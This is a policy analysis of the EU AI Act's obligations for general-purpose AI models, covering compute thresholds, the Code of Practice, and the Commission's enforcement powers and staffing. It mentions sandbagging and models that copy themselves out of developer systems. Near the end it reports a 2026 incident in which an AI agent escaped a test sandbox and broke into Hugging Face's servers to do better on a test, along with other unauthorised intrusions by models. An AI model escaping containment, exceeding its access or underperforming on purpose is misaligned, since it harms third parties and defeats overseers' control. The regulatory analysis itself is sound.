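If the vendor of the hiring tool trained the 405-billion-parameter model further on a billion tokens of CVs and hiring decisions, this would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP by the same formula. A third of the model's original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the vendor would have to do more than 5,000 times as much training to become the model's provider. It would still be the provider of the hiring tool, with the duties that come with that role.

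If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, its threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is classified as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if not. A modifier that exceeds its threshold becomes the provider of the modified model. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on the duties that apply to such models and must notify the Commission. If it is an ordinary general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, the modifier's documentation has to cover only the modification.

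The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test. This makes sense for the thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, since none of them could usefully describe how someone else trained it. But a small amount of fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, which may increase the danger more than extensive further training on legal documents would. The principle in the guidelines would cover such a change because it refers to systemic risk, but a company that relied on the one-third test would reasonably conclude that it had no duties.

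### What training compute misses

As training methods improve, reaching a given level of capability takes less compute. If efficiency rises threefold each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models, matching a model trained at today's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the threshold's purpose. The Act tries to identify the most advanced models, and a model that only matches the leaders of three years earlier is not one of them. The leading companies benefit from the same efficiency gains and usually use more compute as well, so the largest models may stay ahead. But the criticism is much stronger if the aim is to catch any model that could help someone make a weapon, because such a model is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to train.

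Reasoning models raise a different difficulty because the computation they use at run time, after training, does not count towards the threshold. Since late 2024, developers have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering, and the same model generally does better on hard problems when it uses more computation on each one. The training that teaches a model to reason does count, but a company can sell much longer reasoning, or let many copies of the model work together, without adding to the model's total.

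In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model towards the student's total. Suppose a company uses the 405-billion-parameter model to generate five trillion tokens of private training data, then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the data takes about 4 × 10^24, because it needs only two operations per parameter for each token. The total is about half the threshold, even though the student may have gained many of the capabilities of the larger model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The exclusion is practical, since a company that distils a rival's model has no way of knowing how the rival trained it, but it lets developers get a capable model into the lower tier with relatively little compute.

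Training compute has also become a less reliable way to rank the largest models by capability. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI gained more from further training on a smaller model than it would have from a larger pre-training run. GPT-5 could still be well above the 10^25 threshold, so this does not show that the Act missed it. But raising the threshold to exclude older, weaker models could also exclude a newer, stronger model that used less compute.

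### The case for keeping the number, and ways to improve it

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do. A company plans its training compute in advance, but it can't get benchmark scores until there is a model to test. A threshold based on scores would also give companies a reason to make a model do badly on the chosen tests, while compute leaves traces in chip orders, electricity use and cloud bills. The threshold is also easy for small companies to check, since most can establish in a few minutes that they are nowhere near 10^25 floating-point operations.

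The Commission can correct a wrong classification by accepting a company's rebuttal or by designating a model that falls below the threshold. The second remedy is weaker because it depends on the Commission or the scientific panel noticing the model. A company wrongly placed in the upper tier will want to argue its case, but one with a dangerous model below the threshold has no reason to volunteer it. Noticing may be easy when a model is well known and widely tested. It is much harder with a distilled model from a little-known company, and designation may come too late if that company has already published the weights.

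The companies also supply the numbers themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders asking the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. This capacity would be worth building whatever the threshold is, because developers of closed models do not usually publish their training compute and outsiders have to rely on estimates.

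Most proposed improvements would add capability tests to the compute measure. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose. For models with systemic risk, Article 51 already allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on classifying models. It has also published six reports on the capabilities, categorisation and risk evaluation of general-purpose AI models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*.

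It would be sensible to keep compute as the trigger for early notice and use tests to classify the model once it exists. A distilled model could then enter the upper tier because of its test results, and an outdated one could leave without a long dispute. However, it is hard to find tests that stay difficult for long enough to be worth writing into law, since leading models have gone from very low to nearly perfect scores on some benchmarks in little more than a year. Another option is to base the decision on the company instead of the model, for example on how much it spends on AI research. This would cover all of a large developer's distilled and reasoning models, but it would miss a small company with one dangerous model.

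### What the Act does about AGI

The AI Act has no tier for AGI above systemic risk, and it sets no fixed level of ability for the systemic-risk tier. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model belongs in that tier if it is one of the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact, and which models qualify may change as the technology improves and society adapts.

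This saves the EU from having to define AGI. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, the Commission would not need to decide whether the claim was true. A model that plausible would be among the most advanced by any measure, so it would already be in the upper tier if it was on the EU market. (Whether the Act reaches a model that a company uses only internally is a harder question.)

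The disadvantage is that a relative test ignores how dangerous the leading models are. A model that could do most office work would be in the same legal category as a model from 2024 that made frequent mistakes in arithmetic. The more capable model's provider would have more risk to assess and reduce, but would not need extra permission. The test can also release a model from the tier while it is still dangerous. Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, and three years later a dozen others are far more capable. The provider could then argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The hospitals may have fixed their software by then, which is presumably what the Commission means by society adapting, but Article 3(64) does not require this before the model leaves the tier.

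Recital 110 of the Act comes closest to describing the dangers people associate with AGI. It says that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that autonomy, access to tools and the possibility of removing safeguards can also affect these risks. The recital lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning a model acting against what people want. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The same list includes harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation, so legislators did not limit systemic risk to future catastrophes.

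The Act comes closest to addressing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, when Recital 110 lists the risk of models training other models. The recital is not binding and does not say how much of this work a model would have to do before the risk became serious. But the AI Office has begun to follow the subject. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 it gave the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, a review of technological developments that covered the automation of AI research.

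## What EU law and the Code of Practice require of model developers

Every company that puts a GPAI model on the EU market has four duties under the AI Act, most of which concern documents. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act covers all eight duties in a few hundred words, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025.

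### Duties for every model

*Article 53* (European Commission) requires a provider to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to show it to the AI Office and national authorities if they ask. The provider must also give companies that want to build the model into their products the information they need to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

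The duty to inform downstream companies partly solves the hiring tool vendor's problem by giving the vendor a legal claim to some of the developer's information. *Annex XII* (Future of Life Institute) sets the minimum, which includes a general description of the model and the type and origin of its training data. From this, the vendor might learn that the developer used web pages and licensed books, and how it filtered them, but would not learn whether the model marks down foreign qualifications. The developer can also still protect its trade secrets.

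The public summary is more useful to people outside the supply chain, such as novelists who want to know whether a company trained on their books. The Commission published a template for it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), which develops a framework for judging these summaries, describes the template as a six-page form with a 34-paragraph explanatory notice.

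Open-source developers do not have to write the technical documentation or inform downstream companies. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A model whose licence forbids commercial use, for example, does not qualify even if its weights are public. Open-source developers must still produce the copyright policy and the public summary. A downstream vendor can inspect an open model's weights, but it cannot work out the training data from them and, because of the exemption, has no right to ask the developer about it.

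No part of the exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. The provider of such a model, open or closed, also has the duties in *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute). It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those arising during development, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable, or how many days count as undue delay.

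### What signing the Code does

The Code fills these gaps for companies that choose to follow it. Others must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate.

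Following the Code does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. Article 53 gives that presumption only to companies that meet a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, caution that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Commentators often overstate the Code's legal effect by describing the benefit as a "presumption of conformity". *Regulating AI Agents* uses the phrase, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains it as an assumption by regulators that a company following the Code complies with the Act. In principle, the Commission could accept that a company had kept every commitment and still find that it had broken Article 55. But punishing a company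 for following a document that the Commission had endorsed would be awkward, so the distinction would probably matter only after something had gone badly wrong.

The Code has three chapters. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures, of which three concern transparency, five concern copyright and the other 32 apply only to models with systemic risk.

The transparency chapter is mainly a single form that collects the information for regulators and downstream companies. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a developer must normally answer a downstream company's request for further information within 14 days, and must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale. The deadline is an improvement for the vendor, because Article 53 has none. The vendor could ask, for example, whether the developer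 had tested for bias against foreign qualifications, and expect a reply within that time.

Signatories to the copyright chapter promise that their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, will not bypass paywalls and will skip sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers. The crawlers must also obey robots.txt, a file that a website can use to tell automated visitors to stay away. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, companies also commit to safeguards against output that copies protected training material and to a complaints procedure for rightsholders. A company that trains on a dataset someone else scraped is not bound by the robots.txt commitment, although ordinary copyright law still applies. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels economics think tank, accepted the bans on pirated training data and copied output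 but called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright".

### One model through the Safety and Security chapter

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code expects to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train its next model. The model will write software and work as an agent. The developer notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to launch on 1 September.

The developer first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so by 29 March, and then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must include an estimate of when the developer will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. The non-profit METR's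 *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code, shows what a framework might look like for an imaginary company.

**Identifying the risks.** The developer has to assess four risks whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, or causing accidents with such materials
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
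- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a criminal gang using the model to find a flaw in hospital software.

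For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose its highest tier for cyber offence starts when a model can complete 20 of 40 simulated attacks on well-defended networks without help. In its framework, the developer must explain what safeguards it would need at that tier and why they would be enough. The Code does not set the tiers, so another company could put the same threshold at 30.

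**Testing.** The developer runs quick tests during training and a full evaluation before launch. Its testers must try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would to bring out the model's abilities, and must give the model the kinds of tools customers are likely to connect to it. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model does worse on purpose because it detects a test. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most risks. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Code's Safety and Security chapter directly addresses several dangers of agents, including a model's ability to learn new tasks as it works and its potential to collude with other AI systems. However, the chapter binds only the model's developer, and a firm that builds an agent on the model has no duties under the Code.

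**Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators must also test the model, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, meaning it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and gives no other reason for concern. The second exception is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing product. However, a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the comparison without having gone through the Code's process, so a company can rely on an old model that no outsider examined.

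**Deciding whether to proceed.** Suppose the model completes 17 of the 40 attacks, below the threshold of 20. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing and for improvements after launch. If the developer's framework sets that margin at five attacks, any score of 15 or more counts as reaching the tier, so the company cannot launch the model as it stands. It could limit the riskiest abilities to vetted customers and filter everyone else's requests, but it would then have to repeat the assessment to check whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It would also need to define a higher tier.

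The developer must also protect the model's weights. Its security has to withstand at least a group equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It also has to withstand insiders, and the Code counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as an insider. The developer's security goal must cover any other attackers it expects, though the Code does not name foreign governments. A model less capable than one already available for download needs none of this protection, since nobody would gain much by stealing it.

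By 1 September the developer must give the AI Office a model report that justifies the launch and explains what would undermine that justification. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. It must also describe how the company uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. This would give the AI Office some early information about recursive self-improvement.

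The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to launch. If the office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, most of the report can arrive 15 business days late, as long as an interim version with the main justification arrives on time. A signatory has to publish only summaries of its framework and report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

After launching a model, the developer has to keep looking for new dangers. It normally updates its report on the model every six months for as long as the model is among its most capable. It also has to give outside researchers free access for testing, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. It can usually delay publication of those findings by no more than 30 business days.

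If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

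Suppose the gang from the scenario uses the model to break into a hospital's network in November. The developer must report the breach within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that the model was involved. It must then update the report every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. MLex (2025) reports that the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

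A company that runs its own model can search its logs for the gang's requests, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such logs, because the gang would run the model on its own computers. The Code requires companies to follow police reports, the press and social media, but if nobody traced an attack to the model, the deadline for reporting it would never begin.

### How the list of risks narrowed

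The experts published a first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024. It listed six systemic risks, on which companies had to base their assessments, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only four of the six are compulsory in the final text.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | On the list | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | On the list | Compulsory |
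| Cyber offence | On the list | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | On the list | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | On the list | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list | An example to consider |

The experts removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks. They made automated AI research part of a broader risk, so signatories still have to assess it. The experts published a second draft on 19 December 2024, and by the third draft, on 11 March 2025, the compulsory list had the same four risks as the final Code.

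Under the final text, the developer must consider non-discrimination when it draws up its initial list of possible risks, along with privacy, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and other matters. It then decides for itself which of these risks are systemic. If it concludes that discrimination is not, it doesn't have to write scenarios, run tests or set limits for it. It must still describe this process in its model report, so the AI Office can see how it reached the conclusion and challenge it. If the developer decides that discrimination is systemic, it must analyse it as thoroughly as the four compulsory risks, although it can use something other than capability tiers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

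Rights groups objected that this let companies choose whether to assess harms people were already suffering. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained in March 2025 that the draft narrowed what legislators had agreed. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension in the drafting over whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. It calls the result a compromise, but finds "almost no reference to fundamental rights" in the four compulsory risks, apart from harmful manipulation.

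The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk. In a statement published with the final text, they stressed that such a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. On this reading, discrimination fits the definition poorly because a far simpler model can also discriminate, for example by rejecting women's CVs. The Code also had to take account of international approaches, most of which focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

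This is a reasonable reading of the words "specific to", but it does not fully justify the list. Recital 110 lists discrimination too, and the definition refers to fundamental rights. Crude manipulation does not need an advanced model either, yet it stayed on the compulsory list. The drafters could fairly answer that better models are likely to be more persuasive but are not obviously more biased. But a biased model behind fifty hiring tools could do more damage than any single employer could. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were supposed to deal with those tools.

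### Who signed

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, invited every GPAI provider to sign the Code. She called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP. There is no deadline for signing, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a company without a systemic-risk model to sign the safety chapter.

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

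- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM and LINAGORA
- Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

In April 2026, the European Commission's page listed 28 signatories of the Code. By September, eight were no longer listed, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gives no reason on the page for these changes. None of the eight was a leading model developer, so the shorter list is weak evidence about support for the Code among the companies it matters to most.

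xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. This is an unusual choice, since the safety chapter is by far the most demanding of the three, but xAI's main complaint was about copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, as of January 2026 Meta was still the most notable company to have declined, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. Several of these companies publish the weights of capable models, so the Code's commitments don't cover many of the models that are hardest to withdraw once released. The developers must still comply with the Act if they put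 those models on the EU market.

### How the Code compares with what companies already did

Most of the leading developers had their own safety frameworks before the Code. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international review by AI experts, counts at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. These frameworks mainly covered CBRN risks, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by models, which roughly match three of the Code's four compulsory risks. The fourth, harmful manipulation, was the main addition for many companies, though some already considered other risks.

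A company could have a framework and still promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, and the scores were low. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, and drew on practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, said low scores might be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

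SaferAI's results suggest where the Code requires more than companies were already doing, but they can't show how many already complied, because SaferAI did not score the companies against the Code itself. A signatory has to make its tiers measurable, justify each launch to the AI Office and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. A company that had promised only "appropriate" precautions would have to explain what those were.

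The Code's security requirements may change companies' practice the most. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had best kept their earlier voluntary promises on marking AI-generated content and had done worst on protecting model weights. The Code requires developers to encrypt unreleased weights in storage, keep a register of every copy, and limit which staff can access them, or to take other measures that achieve the same protection.

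The Code may do less to make companies' standards comparable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found "substantial variation" among the frameworks. Since each signatory sets its own risk tiers, two companies with equally dangerous models could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about whether to launch.

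## How the European Commission enforces the model rules, and with what effect

The duties of model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later and relied on persuasion in the meantime. In March 2026 an AI Office official said, according to MLex, that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary that the Act already required. The Commission also depended on companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, but "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had not yet led to access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

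Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require companies to provide information and give access to their models, and to fine those that refuse. Companies have until August 2027 to make sure that models already on the EU market before August 2025 comply, so for now the rules apply in full only to newer models.

### From an information request to a recall

The Commission's powers over model providers range from requesting documents to ordering a model off the market. Suppose the developer in the earlier example reports that its model completed 10 of the 40 simulated cyberattacks, below its threshold of 20, and launches it without extra safeguards. Outside researchers then publish tests suggesting that the true figure is much higher.

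The AI Office would probably start with Article 91, which lets it request the documents the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In this case the office might ask for the test logs, the tools the testers gave the model, and how many attempts they allowed it.

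If the answers do not settle the matter, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate a danger to the EU as a whole, even when the company's paperwork is in order. Its testers might find, for example, that the model completes 23 attacks when given better tools.

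Article 93 then allows the Commission to tell the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to limit the model's cyber abilities to vetted customers, for example, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the case. The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes a measure, except in an emergency, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*.

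Having to withdraw a model from the EU market is a serious threat to a company that runs the model on its own servers, because it could immediately lose its European customers. Withdrawal has much less effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so for these models evaluation before release matters far more than any power to act afterwards.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, fails to answer a request, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

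| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies and can be very heavy for a small company, although the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Act's 7% limit is for prohibited practices, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains. Some press reports give the impression that it also applies to model providers. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for example, describes the duties of model providers and then gives the Act's whole range of fines, up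 to €35 million or 7%.

A large fine would also have political consequences. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most companies in the upper tier are American. Civil-society groups and researchers had already urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

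### Warnings and staff

The AI Office cannot test every model constantly, so it needs others to tell it which models to examine. The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts, has the most formal role. It can send the office a "qualified alert", which must be reasoned, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission can then use any of its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information needed for the panel's work.

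In August 2026 the AI Office also had three new channels for outsiders, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One is a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with a provider report violations confidentially. Another lets downstream companies complain about the models they build on. The vendor of the hospital's hiring tool could use it if the model's developer refused to answer questions about bias, and a well-documented complaint could lead the office to send the developer a request under Article 91.

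The third channel, the Complaint Tool, is open to anyone but covers only AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. These are chiefly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. A nurse rejected by the hospital's tool would have to complain to a national authority instead, because the vendor did not make the model.

Staffing is the most obvious weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 people, the regulation and compliance team had 34, and the AI Office had 145 altogether. Politis counts 71 in the two teams combined. These small differences may reflect people joining or leaving.

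Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was "now expanding" the EU AI Office by 38 people, but according to Soares, the posts were only proposed and still depended on the 2027 EU budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the civil-society group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units.

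If about ten companies have models in the upper tier, 38 safety staff amount to fewer than four per company. They can probably read the companies' reports and ask informed questions, but they cannot repeat the companies' tests, since these can take weeks and each company may release several models a year. The office can hire outside evaluators, but someone still has to choose them and check their work. The Digital Omnibus also extended the office's responsibility from systems that companies build on their own models to those built on models from other companies in the same group. According to the European Parliament's summary, which gives no staff numbers, the Commission must provide the office with adequate resources.

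### The Hugging Face incident

The first real test of the Commission's new powers came just before they took effect. In mid-July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. The agent apparently did this to do better on the security test it was taking.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that two of its models were responsible, according to *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that Anthropic revealed at the end of July that three of its models had also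 entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during tests.

These incidents involved cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that every signatory of the Code has to assess. They were awkward for the Commission, which could not yet open a formal case. According to Soares, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe's response "has been silence".

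Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, went further. He complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, The Indian Express reported. A member of Parliament would not necessarily have known about such a briefing. If the officials are right, Benifei was mistaken about how the Commission found out, but his demand for a more active AI Office does not depend on that, because a company can report an incident promptly and still have tested its models carelessly.

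Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has maintained that the Commission has the means to respond, writing at the end of August that it was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Her claim is fair for models that companies sell in Europe, but less convincing for the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack, because the Act may not have applied to it.

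### Models that are not on the market

Like other product law, the AI Act mostly applies when a company places something on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. Recital 97 exempts a company's use of its own models for "purely internal processes", provided those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

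| Where the model is | Whether the duties for models apply |
|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | Yes |
| Inside the developer's own product, on sale in the EU | Yes, because Recital 97 treats the model as being on the market too |
| Under test before release | Disputed |
| In use only inside the company | No, if the use meets both conditions in Recital 97 |

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover a model under test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official responded to them in October 2026. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

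This position is easy to defend as policy but much weaker as a reading of the text. It would be strange if a company had fewer duties because its dangerous model escaped before the company could sell it. But placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, in the course of business, for others to distribute or use, and OpenAI did not supply its unreleased model to Hugging Face. The EU's Court of Justice might well decide that a break-in is a matter for criminal law and damages claims, not a kind of supply covered by product law.

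The Commission has better arguments for the released model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI already had duties for it, and Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines also treat a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. OpenAI could object that its customers used a different version from the one tested, since it said the models had "reduced cyber refusals" for the evaluation, meaning they turned down fewer requests for help with hacking. But a provider has to test its models in roughly this condition to find out what they can do, so it would be odd if the Act did not cover tests that it requires.

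The same argument might extend to an unreleased model that its developer intends to sell in Europe. The Act requires developers to give notice of a systemic-risk model before it goes on sale, and a duty to reduce risks "from development" would mean little if it began only at launch. On this view, the official conceded more than the text requires by promising not to apply the rules during testing. That promise also means the Commission would act only after an escape had caused damage, although these duties are meant to prevent escapes.

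The gap is widest for a model that a company never intends to sell. Suppose a developer in California trains a model far better than its commercial ones and uses it for a year to write code and design new models, without making it available to customers in Europe. The developer could claim the exemption in Recital 97 for purely internal processes. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't apply because the internal model helped to build products that the company sells to others, which makes its work essential to them. Even if the Commission were right, it would still need to show that the model was on the EU market.

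Internal use matters for the most serious general-capability risks because a company would probably use its most capable systems itself before selling them. Recursive self-improvement could happen entirely within a company. The Code covers internal use in the report that accompanies a launch, so the AI Office may learn about an internal model only through the products that came out of it.

At the time of the July attack, OpenAI's duties had applied for nearly a year, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. If it later fined the company over the attack, it would have to show that it was not applying its new power retroactively. It would have a stronger case over incidents after 2 August, or over security failures that continued past that date.

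### The first requests for information

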